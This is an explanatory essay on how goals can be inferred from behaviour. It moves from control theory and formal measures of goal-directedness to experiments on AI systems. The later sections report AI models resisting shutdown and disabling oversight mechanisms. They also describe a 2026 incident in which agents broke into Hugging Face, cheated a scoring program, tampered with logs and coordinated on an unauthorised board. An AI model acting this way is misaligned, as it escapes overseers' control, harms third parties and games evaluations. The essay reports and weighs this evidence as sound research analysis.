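A chess player who loses every game may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and choose his moves very well for that purpose. He may also want nothing and move out of habit, or want to make exactly the moves he makes. Each explanation predicts the same moves in every position, including those an experimenter sets up to test him. Asking him doesn't help in principle either, because his answer is more behaviour, and he may be bad at giving answers that serve his ends.

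Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that choosing a simple explanation doesn't solve this problem, even though it would rule out some absurdly complicated ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A program that produces any successful explanation must contain enough information to produce π, and it then needs only a few more lines to express "he wants nothing and does π" or "he wants to do π". These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest.

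The opposite explanation is nearly as short as the sensible one. Define a reversed planner −p that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

If a person wanted the opposite of everything we ordinarily take him to want, and planned in exactly the wrong way to get it, he would behave just as he does now. Formally, this account differs from the ordinary one by only two minus signs.

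The ordinary account is longer because it has to include the person's mistakes. For example, people will pay different amounts for an item after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to state how strong the effect is in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that every reasonable account is more complicated than the empty ones, but they can't prove it because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". Their result also assumes a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, as they are in most languages.

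In the corridor example, ordinary inference relies on the extra assumption that someone who wants to reach the left door tends to step towards it. The probabilities of .8 and .3 express that assumption. If they were swapped, so that such a person stepped left with probability .3 and someone who wanted the right door did so with probability .8, the same three steps would make the right door about 95% likely. We can't tell from the steps which pair of probabilities is correct.

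Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that people can know each other's goals. People often agree about what someone wants and where he went wrong, so they must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. The paper calls these normative assumptions. A common one, used in Baker and colleagues' model, is that people are right on average and err at random. It fails when errors are systematic, because an observer who relies on it will mistake a repeated error for a preference. Other researchers have tried to allow for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, while inferring what the person wants.

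The theorem is less of a problem for goal-directed behaviour in the narrow sense. If a driver corrects for every gust of wind and stays in the middle of her lane, the middle is her reference state by definition, even if someone could construct a contrived explanation in which she wants to be in the ditch. The definition works because it infers the goal from successful control. That is itself a normative assumption, though a modest one, and it doesn't help identify the goal of a driver who keeps ending up in the ditch.

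### Control without correlation

Some statistical methods try to infer causes directly from a record, without assumptions about planning. They use correlations among many variables to work out which arrangements of causes could have produced them. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that these methods fail when the record includes data from a control system.

His simplest example resembles the driver in the crosswind. As before, q is the controlled variable, o is the output, d is the disturbance and r is the reference state. This time the error determines how fast the output changes:

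do/dt = k(r − q)

q = o + d

Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds with r = 0, k = 100 and a slowly varying random disturbance. The disturbance affects the output only through q. The correlations were as follows:

| Variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | .002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | .043 |
| Disturbance and output | No | −.999 |

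Kennaway treats any correlation here below about .05 as indistinguishable from zero. Correlations are negligible between variables that are directly linked and almost perfect between those that aren't. Powers found a similar pattern with human participants, whose stick movements mirrored a disturbance they couldn't see.

The near-zero correlation between output and controlled variable follows from the first equation. With r = 0, the output changes at the rate −kq. In the long run, a quantity that stays within limits has no correlation with its own rate of change. For example, the sea at a given height is rising as often as it is falling, so its height doesn't help predict its direction. Therefore q has no long-run correlation with the output, even though it determines exactly how fast the output changes.

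Many methods for inferring causes assume *faithfulness*, roughly that if one variable affects another, the two will be correlated. The usual justification is that two effects would cancel exactly only by a fluke. But a control system works by cancelling the effects of disturbances, and Kennaway found that changing the settings or collecting more data didn't restore the missing correlations. A researcher who relied on faithfulness might conclude that the disturbance acts directly on the output and that q plays no part.

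Measuring most of the disturbance doesn't help much. In another simulation, the measured disturbances accounted for 90% of the total variance. The sum of these disturbances and the output still correlated only .13 with q, because the unmeasured part was about seven times as large as the small variations that remained in q.

Experiments can find the missing links, but they need care. An experimenter who tries to fix a room's temperature by force either overpowers the thermostat and learns little about how it normally works, or fails and adds another disturbance. Kennaway also imagines someone who puts a candle beside a thermostat and finds that the rest of the room gets colder and the furnace burns less. If she doesn't know about the thermostat, she may look for how the furnace detects candles. He recommends the disturbance test instead. A record can sometimes serve the same purpose if it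 happens to include the disturbances and the observer suspects control.

Under a steady push, Kennaway's controller brings q all the way back to r, unlike a marble or a spring. Not every control system does this. The driver with a gain of 99 left 1% of the crosswind's effect uncorrected.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the question of whether something has a goal into a calculation. They started from Dennett's view that we attribute goals when doing so helps us to predict. A *device*, in their terms, is something that an observer describes by listing its responses to what it encounters. An *agent* is something that an observer describes by the result it is trying to achieve. If D is the probability of the record on the device description and A its probability on the agent description, and the two start out equally likely, then

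P(agent | record) = A/(A + D)

In Orseau and colleagues' test world, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, it is heading for one balloon and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. If it is a device, it follows a table that gives an action for each combination of its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With 24 combinations and four possible actions, there are 4²⁴ tables, or roughly 280 trillion. They averaged over all of these tables and over less reliable versions of each.

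Averaging makes a large difference to the earlier example. Suppose the triangle takes three steps left, straight towards one balloon and away from the other three, with the same kind of cell in front of it each time. Averaged over all devices, the first step has a probability of 1/4. Each step left makes another more likely, so the next two have probabilities of 2/5 and 3/6, which makes D = .05. For an agent heading for the left balloon with an unknown error rate, the steps have probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which multiply to .25. Averaging over the four balloons makes A about .07, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is .58.

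After ten steps to the left, Orseau and colleagues' formulas put the probability of an agent at about .87, while the observer who had the always-left device in mind from the start put the probability of that device at about .90. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same ten steps. They differ because the formulas spread the prior probability of a device over trillions of devices, while the observer had a particular one in mind. The paper's subtitle calls this "a relative definition of agency", which seems right.

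The calculation also shows why the wall is so informative. The table has a separate entry for facing a wall, and until the triangle meets one, nothing in its past behaviour shows what that entry is. A step up and round the wall therefore has a probability of only 1/4 if the triangle is a device. An agent heading for the left balloon would take that step with probability 4/5, because its goal can be used to predict what it will do even in circumstances it hasn't met yet. After three steps left, that one step raises the probability that the triangle is an agent from .58 to about .8.

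More generally, Orseau and colleagues propose giving longer descriptions a lower prior probability. A stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "turn on the heater when it is cold" is about as short as "keep the room at 68°F". The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves doesn't search ahead, but the prior favours describing it as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and a device description would need a huge list of numbers.

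By the same reasoning, Block's table for holding the knot over the dot would probably count as an agent, because its goal can be described much more briefly than its contents. People who think the table has no goals will see this as a mistake. Orseau and colleagues also note a problem with measuring length alone. A device description can include a short general-purpose program for working out how to pursue a goal, so it need never be much longer than the agent description. They suggest also counting the time needed to compute each prediction, but this can penalise devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent. They must then penalise agents too.

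### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with a different rival, which is random behaviour. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single choice among n options, let π(a) be how often the system really chooses option a, and let U(a) be how well that option serves the proposed goal. The measure is then

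max over β of Σ π(a) log₂[n q(a)], where q(a) ∝ e^(βU(a))

The term q(a) is the prediction of someone who assumes that the system pursues the goal imperfectly, with β chosen to make the prediction as accurate as possible. This prediction has the same form as Baker and colleagues' rule for imperfect planning. The score is zero if assuming the goal gives predictions of the behaviour that are no better than chance.

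A mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on the left. If the mouse chooses at random, it scores 0. If it goes left 80% of the time, it scores 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits. If it always goes left, it scores 1 bit, the maximum for two options. But the device that always steps left also scores 1 bit, because the measure compares it only with random behaviour. Moving the cheese distinguishes the two. If the cheese is on the right half the time, a mouse that follows the smell still scores 1 bit, but the device scores 0.

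MacDermott and colleagues noticed that a careless choice of goal would make their measure trivial, because any behaviour serves the goal of behaving in exactly that way. This is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's empty explanations. To avoid it, the observer can restrict the candidate goals to states of the world, such as where the mouse ends up, and leave out the mouse's own actions.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises several problems for this approach. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good and the mouse scores zero for cheese-seeking, however hard it searches. The same problem arises for a chemist looking for an element that doesn't exist. If a black hole replaces the cheese, every path ends there, so whether the mouse was seeking it depends on how the observer sets up the problem. The observer also has to decide whether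 the goal is this piece of cheese or any piece, and whether the mouse wants to eat it now or keep it for later.

Their case of two mice is harder to model mathematically. If both are racing for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

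Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Their examples support the second claim better than the first. Once an observer has specified the goal, the options and what the mouse can smell, her opinion doesn't affect whether the goal predicts the mouse's choices better than chance. Those specifications determine what the score measures, and changing the maze can often show that she left something out. For example, if the mouse ignores a new piece of cheese in the same place, "cheese" was too broad a description of its goal.

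Looking inside the system still requires these choices. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from the internal activity of neural networks, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that such a classifier still has to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one. Rajcic and Søgaard are more hopeful about Everitt and colleagues' method, which first measures what a system can do and then how fully it uses that ability for a given goal. This helps distinguish a mouse that doesn't want cheese from one that can't reach it.

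### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. One can write this in symbols. Let T stand for how actions lead to results, and let π_T be the policy that the system has when T holds. The system is an agent if

π_T ≠ π_T′ for some other way T′ in which its actions might have worked

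A falling stone doesn't meet this condition, because nothing would make it fall differently in order to land somewhere else. Someone who walks to the left door to get a drink does meet it, since she would walk to the right-hand door if the drinks were there. But if she is dancing and cares only about the steps, changing what they lead to may not change what she does, so the definition might wrongly exclude her.

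The test proposed by Kenton and colleagues resembles the disturbance test. Both depend on what would happen if circumstances were different, and in both an unchanging response counts against a goal. But a disturbance acts on the result without altering the effects of the system's actions, so the system can cancel it by following the same rule as before. Kenton and colleagues test whether the system would change the rule itself if its actions had different effects.

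The driver in the crosswind steers by G(r − q), with r = 0 and a gain of 99. If the steering becomes half as effective, the same rule still works, but the wind now leaves her about 0.2 units from the middle instead of 0.1. The larger error makes her turn the wheel almost twice as far. Her output has changed under the same policy, so an observer who saw only the extra steering couldn't conclude that she had adapted in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

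If somebody reverses the steering, so that turning the wheel left sends the car right, a driver who keeps following the same rule will go off the road. With room to practise, the driver will eventually learn to turn the other way. A thermostat whose heater and air conditioner have been swapped will never adapt like this. It passed the disturbance test before the swap, but on its own it fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

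The result depends on how much time the system has and on what counts as part of it. A driver who crashes in the first second has no time to show that she could have learned. A thermostat and the engineer who installed it, taken together, do adapt, because she would have wired it differently if the connections had worked the other way round. Similarly, a program that learns by trial and error would have ended up with a different policy if its actions had had different effects during training. Once it has stopped learning, though, it may carry on as before when somebody changes those effects.

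## Tests on AI systems: what changing the situation reveals about their goals

When a trained program's surroundings change, what it keeps doing may show what it learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simple video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program controlling the figure was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes moves that lead to a reward more likely. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the program became good at reaching it. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the figure generally ignored it and went on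 to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

The program's success in training could not have shown what it was pursuing. When the coin is at the right-hand end, a program that seeks coins, one that seeks the end wall and one that just keeps going right can all make the same moves and earn the same points. More levels of this kind would not have helped tell them apart, however varied the obstacles, but moving the coin helps because only a program that seeks coins has a reason to go out of its way for it.

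The figure could still have been heading either for the wall or to the right, because each level ends in a wall at its far right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made an end wall that the figure could pass through. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was heading right rather than for the wall.

Evidence from inside the program pointed to a different goal, reaching the wall. One component, the critic, estimates how promising each situation is and guides the learning of the component that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and were about the same whether or not a coin was visible.

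Counting coins could also have led an observer to mistake the program for a moderately skilled coin-seeker. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a program trained in this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a figure crossing the level often runs into the coin. The trained program's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

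More varied training largely corrected the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

A system can fail in a new situation without pursuing a different goal. For example, a program that has memorised one route through a maze will get lost if it starts somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' calculation, which compares descriptions of a system as an agent and as a device, to two kinds of failure. The calculated probability of being an agent was .9999 for a program that headed for the goal's old location, but only .07 for one that had memorised a route and otherwise moved at random.

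### Lack of skill or lack of effort

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and they can also act if someone connects them to tools. A user can give a model a goal in the prompt, the text that the model receives, much as an experimenter can tell a volunteer to hold a knot over a dot. The prompt may also cast the model in a role, such as a trader under pressure, and the model may then act as such a character would. Training may be another source of goals, because developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

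A model that fails to achieve the goal in its prompt may be pursuing something else or may just lack the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. In one task, they asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. Averaging 16 readings of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm.

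The researchers first tested each skill separately, for example by asking a model only to measure one block. From its errors, they simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it used that skill fully. Its goal-directedness score is then

(actual result − random result)/(result at full skill − random result)

Two blocks chosen at random from four make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm. It beats random choice by 1.2 cm when it could have beaten it by 1.8 cm, so it scores 1.2/1.8, or about .67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

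Most of the eight models scored below the maximum on some tasks. All of them took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height, it measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, though no block could be that tall.

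Everitt and colleagues also tried a simple disturbance. They asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks and made it fall when it reached a certain height, so that a model had to start again or give up. Models that scored higher on the main tasks tended to rebuild the tower more, though the Gemini models didn't fit this pattern.

Persistence doesn't always mean that a model is pursuing a goal. Some of the weaker models got stuck measuring the same block repeatedly, like the device that always steps left. A low score also doesn't show that a model has no goal. If developers have trained it to finish quickly, it may be giving up a little height to save time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they measured only how fully models pursued the goal in the prompt.

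### Keeping a goal under pressure

A model may also pursue the goal in its prompt at first and later stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt set one of two goals, either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, and no stock served both. The models then received news articles and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no direct instruction to switch to it.

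The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget that went into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt simply gave profit as the goal, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it gave emissions. Telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in both cases. A human manager might also change strategy after emails from unhappy stakeholders, so some of the drift under the looser prompt may have been a sensible interpretation of what the fund wanted.

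These emails don't move any money. Unlike the disturbances in Powers's experiments, they can affect the portfolio only by changing what the model does, perhaps by changing its goal. The experiment therefore tests how firmly a model keeps a goal that the experimenters already know, and wouldn't identify an unknown one.

A model can also pass this test just by repeating its first trades. Arike and colleagues therefore told models to pursue profit until the fund reached a target and then switch to reducing emissions, which meant reversing what they had been doing. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, some of which had 64 such rounds. Across models, keeping the old stocks was a more common failure than buying more of them.

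To find out why models drifted, the researchers replaced the rounds of trading with one meaningless message of the same length. The models drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main reason. The researchers then kept the messages to the models but replaced the models' replies with nonsense. The more replies they replaced, the more the models drifted, apparently because they copied the pattern. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

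*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In another test, the researchers replaced the goal in a model's prompt with the opposite one and had the model continue from its own record. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one.

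A model that drifts from its goal after taking over someone else's portfolio may have lost track of the goal, assumed that its predecessor had good reasons, or misunderstood the instruction. GPT-5-mini drifted under a prompt that didn't say whether "the entire budget" included stocks the fund already held. It stopped drifting when Menon and colleagues added that it did.

### Finishing the task or staying switched on

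Unclear instructions can also make a model look as if its goal is to survive. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working through maths problems. A shutdown would also have left the work unfinished, so a model could have resisted either to keep running or to finish the problems.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was resisting shutdown to stay switched on or to finish its maths task. When they told it clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied in all of 1,000 runs. It did so even when they added that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time under the original instructions if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. By then, resisting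 could no longer help it finish the maths, but would have helped it stay switched on just as much as before. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied fully in these tests.

Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. A model might also have a mild preference for staying on that a clear instruction always overrides, a possibility Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Its paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions.

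One commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. In the commenter's view, the models worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, and the clearer instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. The same reasoning would apply to almost any task, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step it might lead to. Someone replied that the experiment gives evidence only that the models avoid shutdown to finish a particular task, not that they have a general tendency to avoid it.

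Both sides treat staying switched on as a means to finishing the maths, but they disagree about how worrying this is. For someone who needs to stop a system halfway through a task, it may matter little whether the system resists for its own sake or to finish the task. The difference matters more to someone trying to prevent the resistance, because if the system resists in order to finish the task, giving the shutdown priority over the task seems to work well.

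### When a model suspects a test

In some runs, Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, which suggested another explanation for its failure to comply. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found such remarks in 33% of the runs in which it didn't comply. When the instructions warned that a shutdown message might come and that Gemini must obey it, Gemini failed to comply much less often, but 89% of those failures included such remarks. Both figures cover only runs in which Gemini didn't comply, so they can't show whether this reasoning made it less likely to comply.

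A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it otherwise would, as may a detective who realises why the fugitive keeps turning. Clearer instructions make the model's priorities less ambiguous, but they don't remove this difficulty, because a suspicious model also learns from them which response the tester wants.

*Why did my model do that?* describes changing one feature of a situation as by far the most effective way to check an explanation of a model's behaviour, but asks how researchers can know what the change altered. The researchers usually have no ground truth about a model's motives, so they look for agreement between different methods. The paper traces one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to a wish to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had constructed for it. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that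 conflicting instructions and unintended hints can produce interesting behaviour that reveals little about the model's goals.

### Looking inside the model

Evidence from inside a model can help explain its mistakes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square, one step at a time. They first changed the grids without making them harder, by rotating or reflecting them or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so it was not simply relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

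A useless object did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. If so, its training had given it a weak tendency to pursue a second goal in addition to the one in the prompt.

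Arghal and colleagues then trained a second program, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the numbers that GPT-OSS-20B computes internally. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but was worse at finding walls. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the real grid had matched the probe's reconstruction. The model may therefore have been trying to reach the goal when it made some of these mistakes, but with an inaccurate map of the grid.

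That figure probably overstates how many mistakes the map explains. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, 87% of the model's moves were right for the real grid and only 83% for the reconstructed one. The map did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but that also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

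A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal numbers with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the numbers throughout its layers at once, and only at certain points in the text, so they leave open whether the map the probe finds guides the model's choices. The coin game gives a reason for caution, because the critic gave the wall a high value while the figure ran straight through it.

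### The comparison with ape-language research

Some researchers claim that AI models already scheme, meaning they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers would not want. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare the evidence for this with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new combination with a meaning of its own. But she might have been signing "water" and "bird" separately, and a single example isn't enough to tell which.

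The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. When he reviewed recordings of Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace suggested that the chimpanzees had learned to keep signing, without any grammar, until they got what they wanted.

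Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They say researchers rely too much on anecdotes, often lack control conditions, describe models in language suited to human minds, and don't say clearly what would count as scheming. In one of the experiments they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to achieve the goal. The instruction may have worked like a trainer's prompt, in which case the experiment shows that a model can do this but is weaker evidence that it tends to.

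Summerfield and colleagues accept that models could scheme. They point out that training can reward the wrong thing, that models learn from text full of human schemes, and that models already pursue intermediate aims nobody gave them. They object to the quality of the evidence, and some researchers have largely addressed that objection. Arike and colleagues compared each run under pressure with a run without pressure and made no claims about the models' inner states. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a simpler explanation directly, much as Terrace did with Nim.

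Researchers who report single cases can reply that one well-documented case may be enough to show that a system can do something dangerous, even if it doesn't show how often this happens or why. Whether the system meant to do it matters less here than it did for Washoe, whose "water bird" was not a phrase if she was only naming two things. If a model disables an oversight mechanism, the mechanism stops working whatever the model's motive. Experimenters can also run the same model a thousand times and change one sentence, whereas Terrace could not raise Nim again without the prompting.

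### Inferring motives from the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

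The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. This fits the investigators' conclusion, because agents that can already cheat still need to know what the scoring program will accept. The agents also seem to have been pursuing a result and not just repeating a habit, since they kept working on one problem for days by various means.

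The investigators also had the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. These messages are useful evidence because the agents wrote them to get something done, not to answer an investigator's questions. But noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so they could not assume that every record was genuine.

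Genuine reasoning can be incomplete too. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to exam questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned them in their written reasoning in only 20–30% of cases. An agent's failure to mention a motive is therefore weak evidence that it didn't have one.

The agents may also have had different motives. About 700 of them took part in the attack, so roughly 500 did not. One agent whose reasoning appears in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* suspected another of trying to reach hidden records, called this "malicious" and decided not to participate. Some agents that joined in may have been continuing what they saw others doing, as the newer models did when they took over a drifting portfolio. Records of each agent's actions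 can show what it contributed, but it is harder to tell which agents would have attacked Hugging Face alone.

A commenter on a post by one of the investigators, originally from the blog Planned Obsolescence, proposed a simpler explanation. The agents may have been trying very hard to complete their task, and may have communicated, hidden information and influenced the evaluator because this helped them do so. This is compatible with the investigators' conclusion, since understanding the scoring program could help agents get a high score. One test would be to tell agents in a secure copy of the environment exactly how the scoring works. If they lost interest in intruding elsewhere, they probably wanted to know about the scoring, but they might still look for other ways to cheat.

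The records show only what agents did in one set of circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether agents would have gone further under different conditions, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

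### Agency and moral status

Whether a system pursues goals may also bear on its moral status, meaning whether its interests matter for its own sake. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long and colleagues treat agency and consciousness as separate possible grounds for moral status. The agency they have in mind is richer than a thermostat's and involves something like beliefs, desires and intentions. Tests that change a system's situation can provide evidence of agency, although Block's table shows that a system can resist disturbances without having this richer kind. The tests don't provide similar evidence of experience. If a model rebuilds a tower each time it falls, we have some reason to think it is trying to build the tower, but we can't tell from this whether it feels anything when the tower falls.
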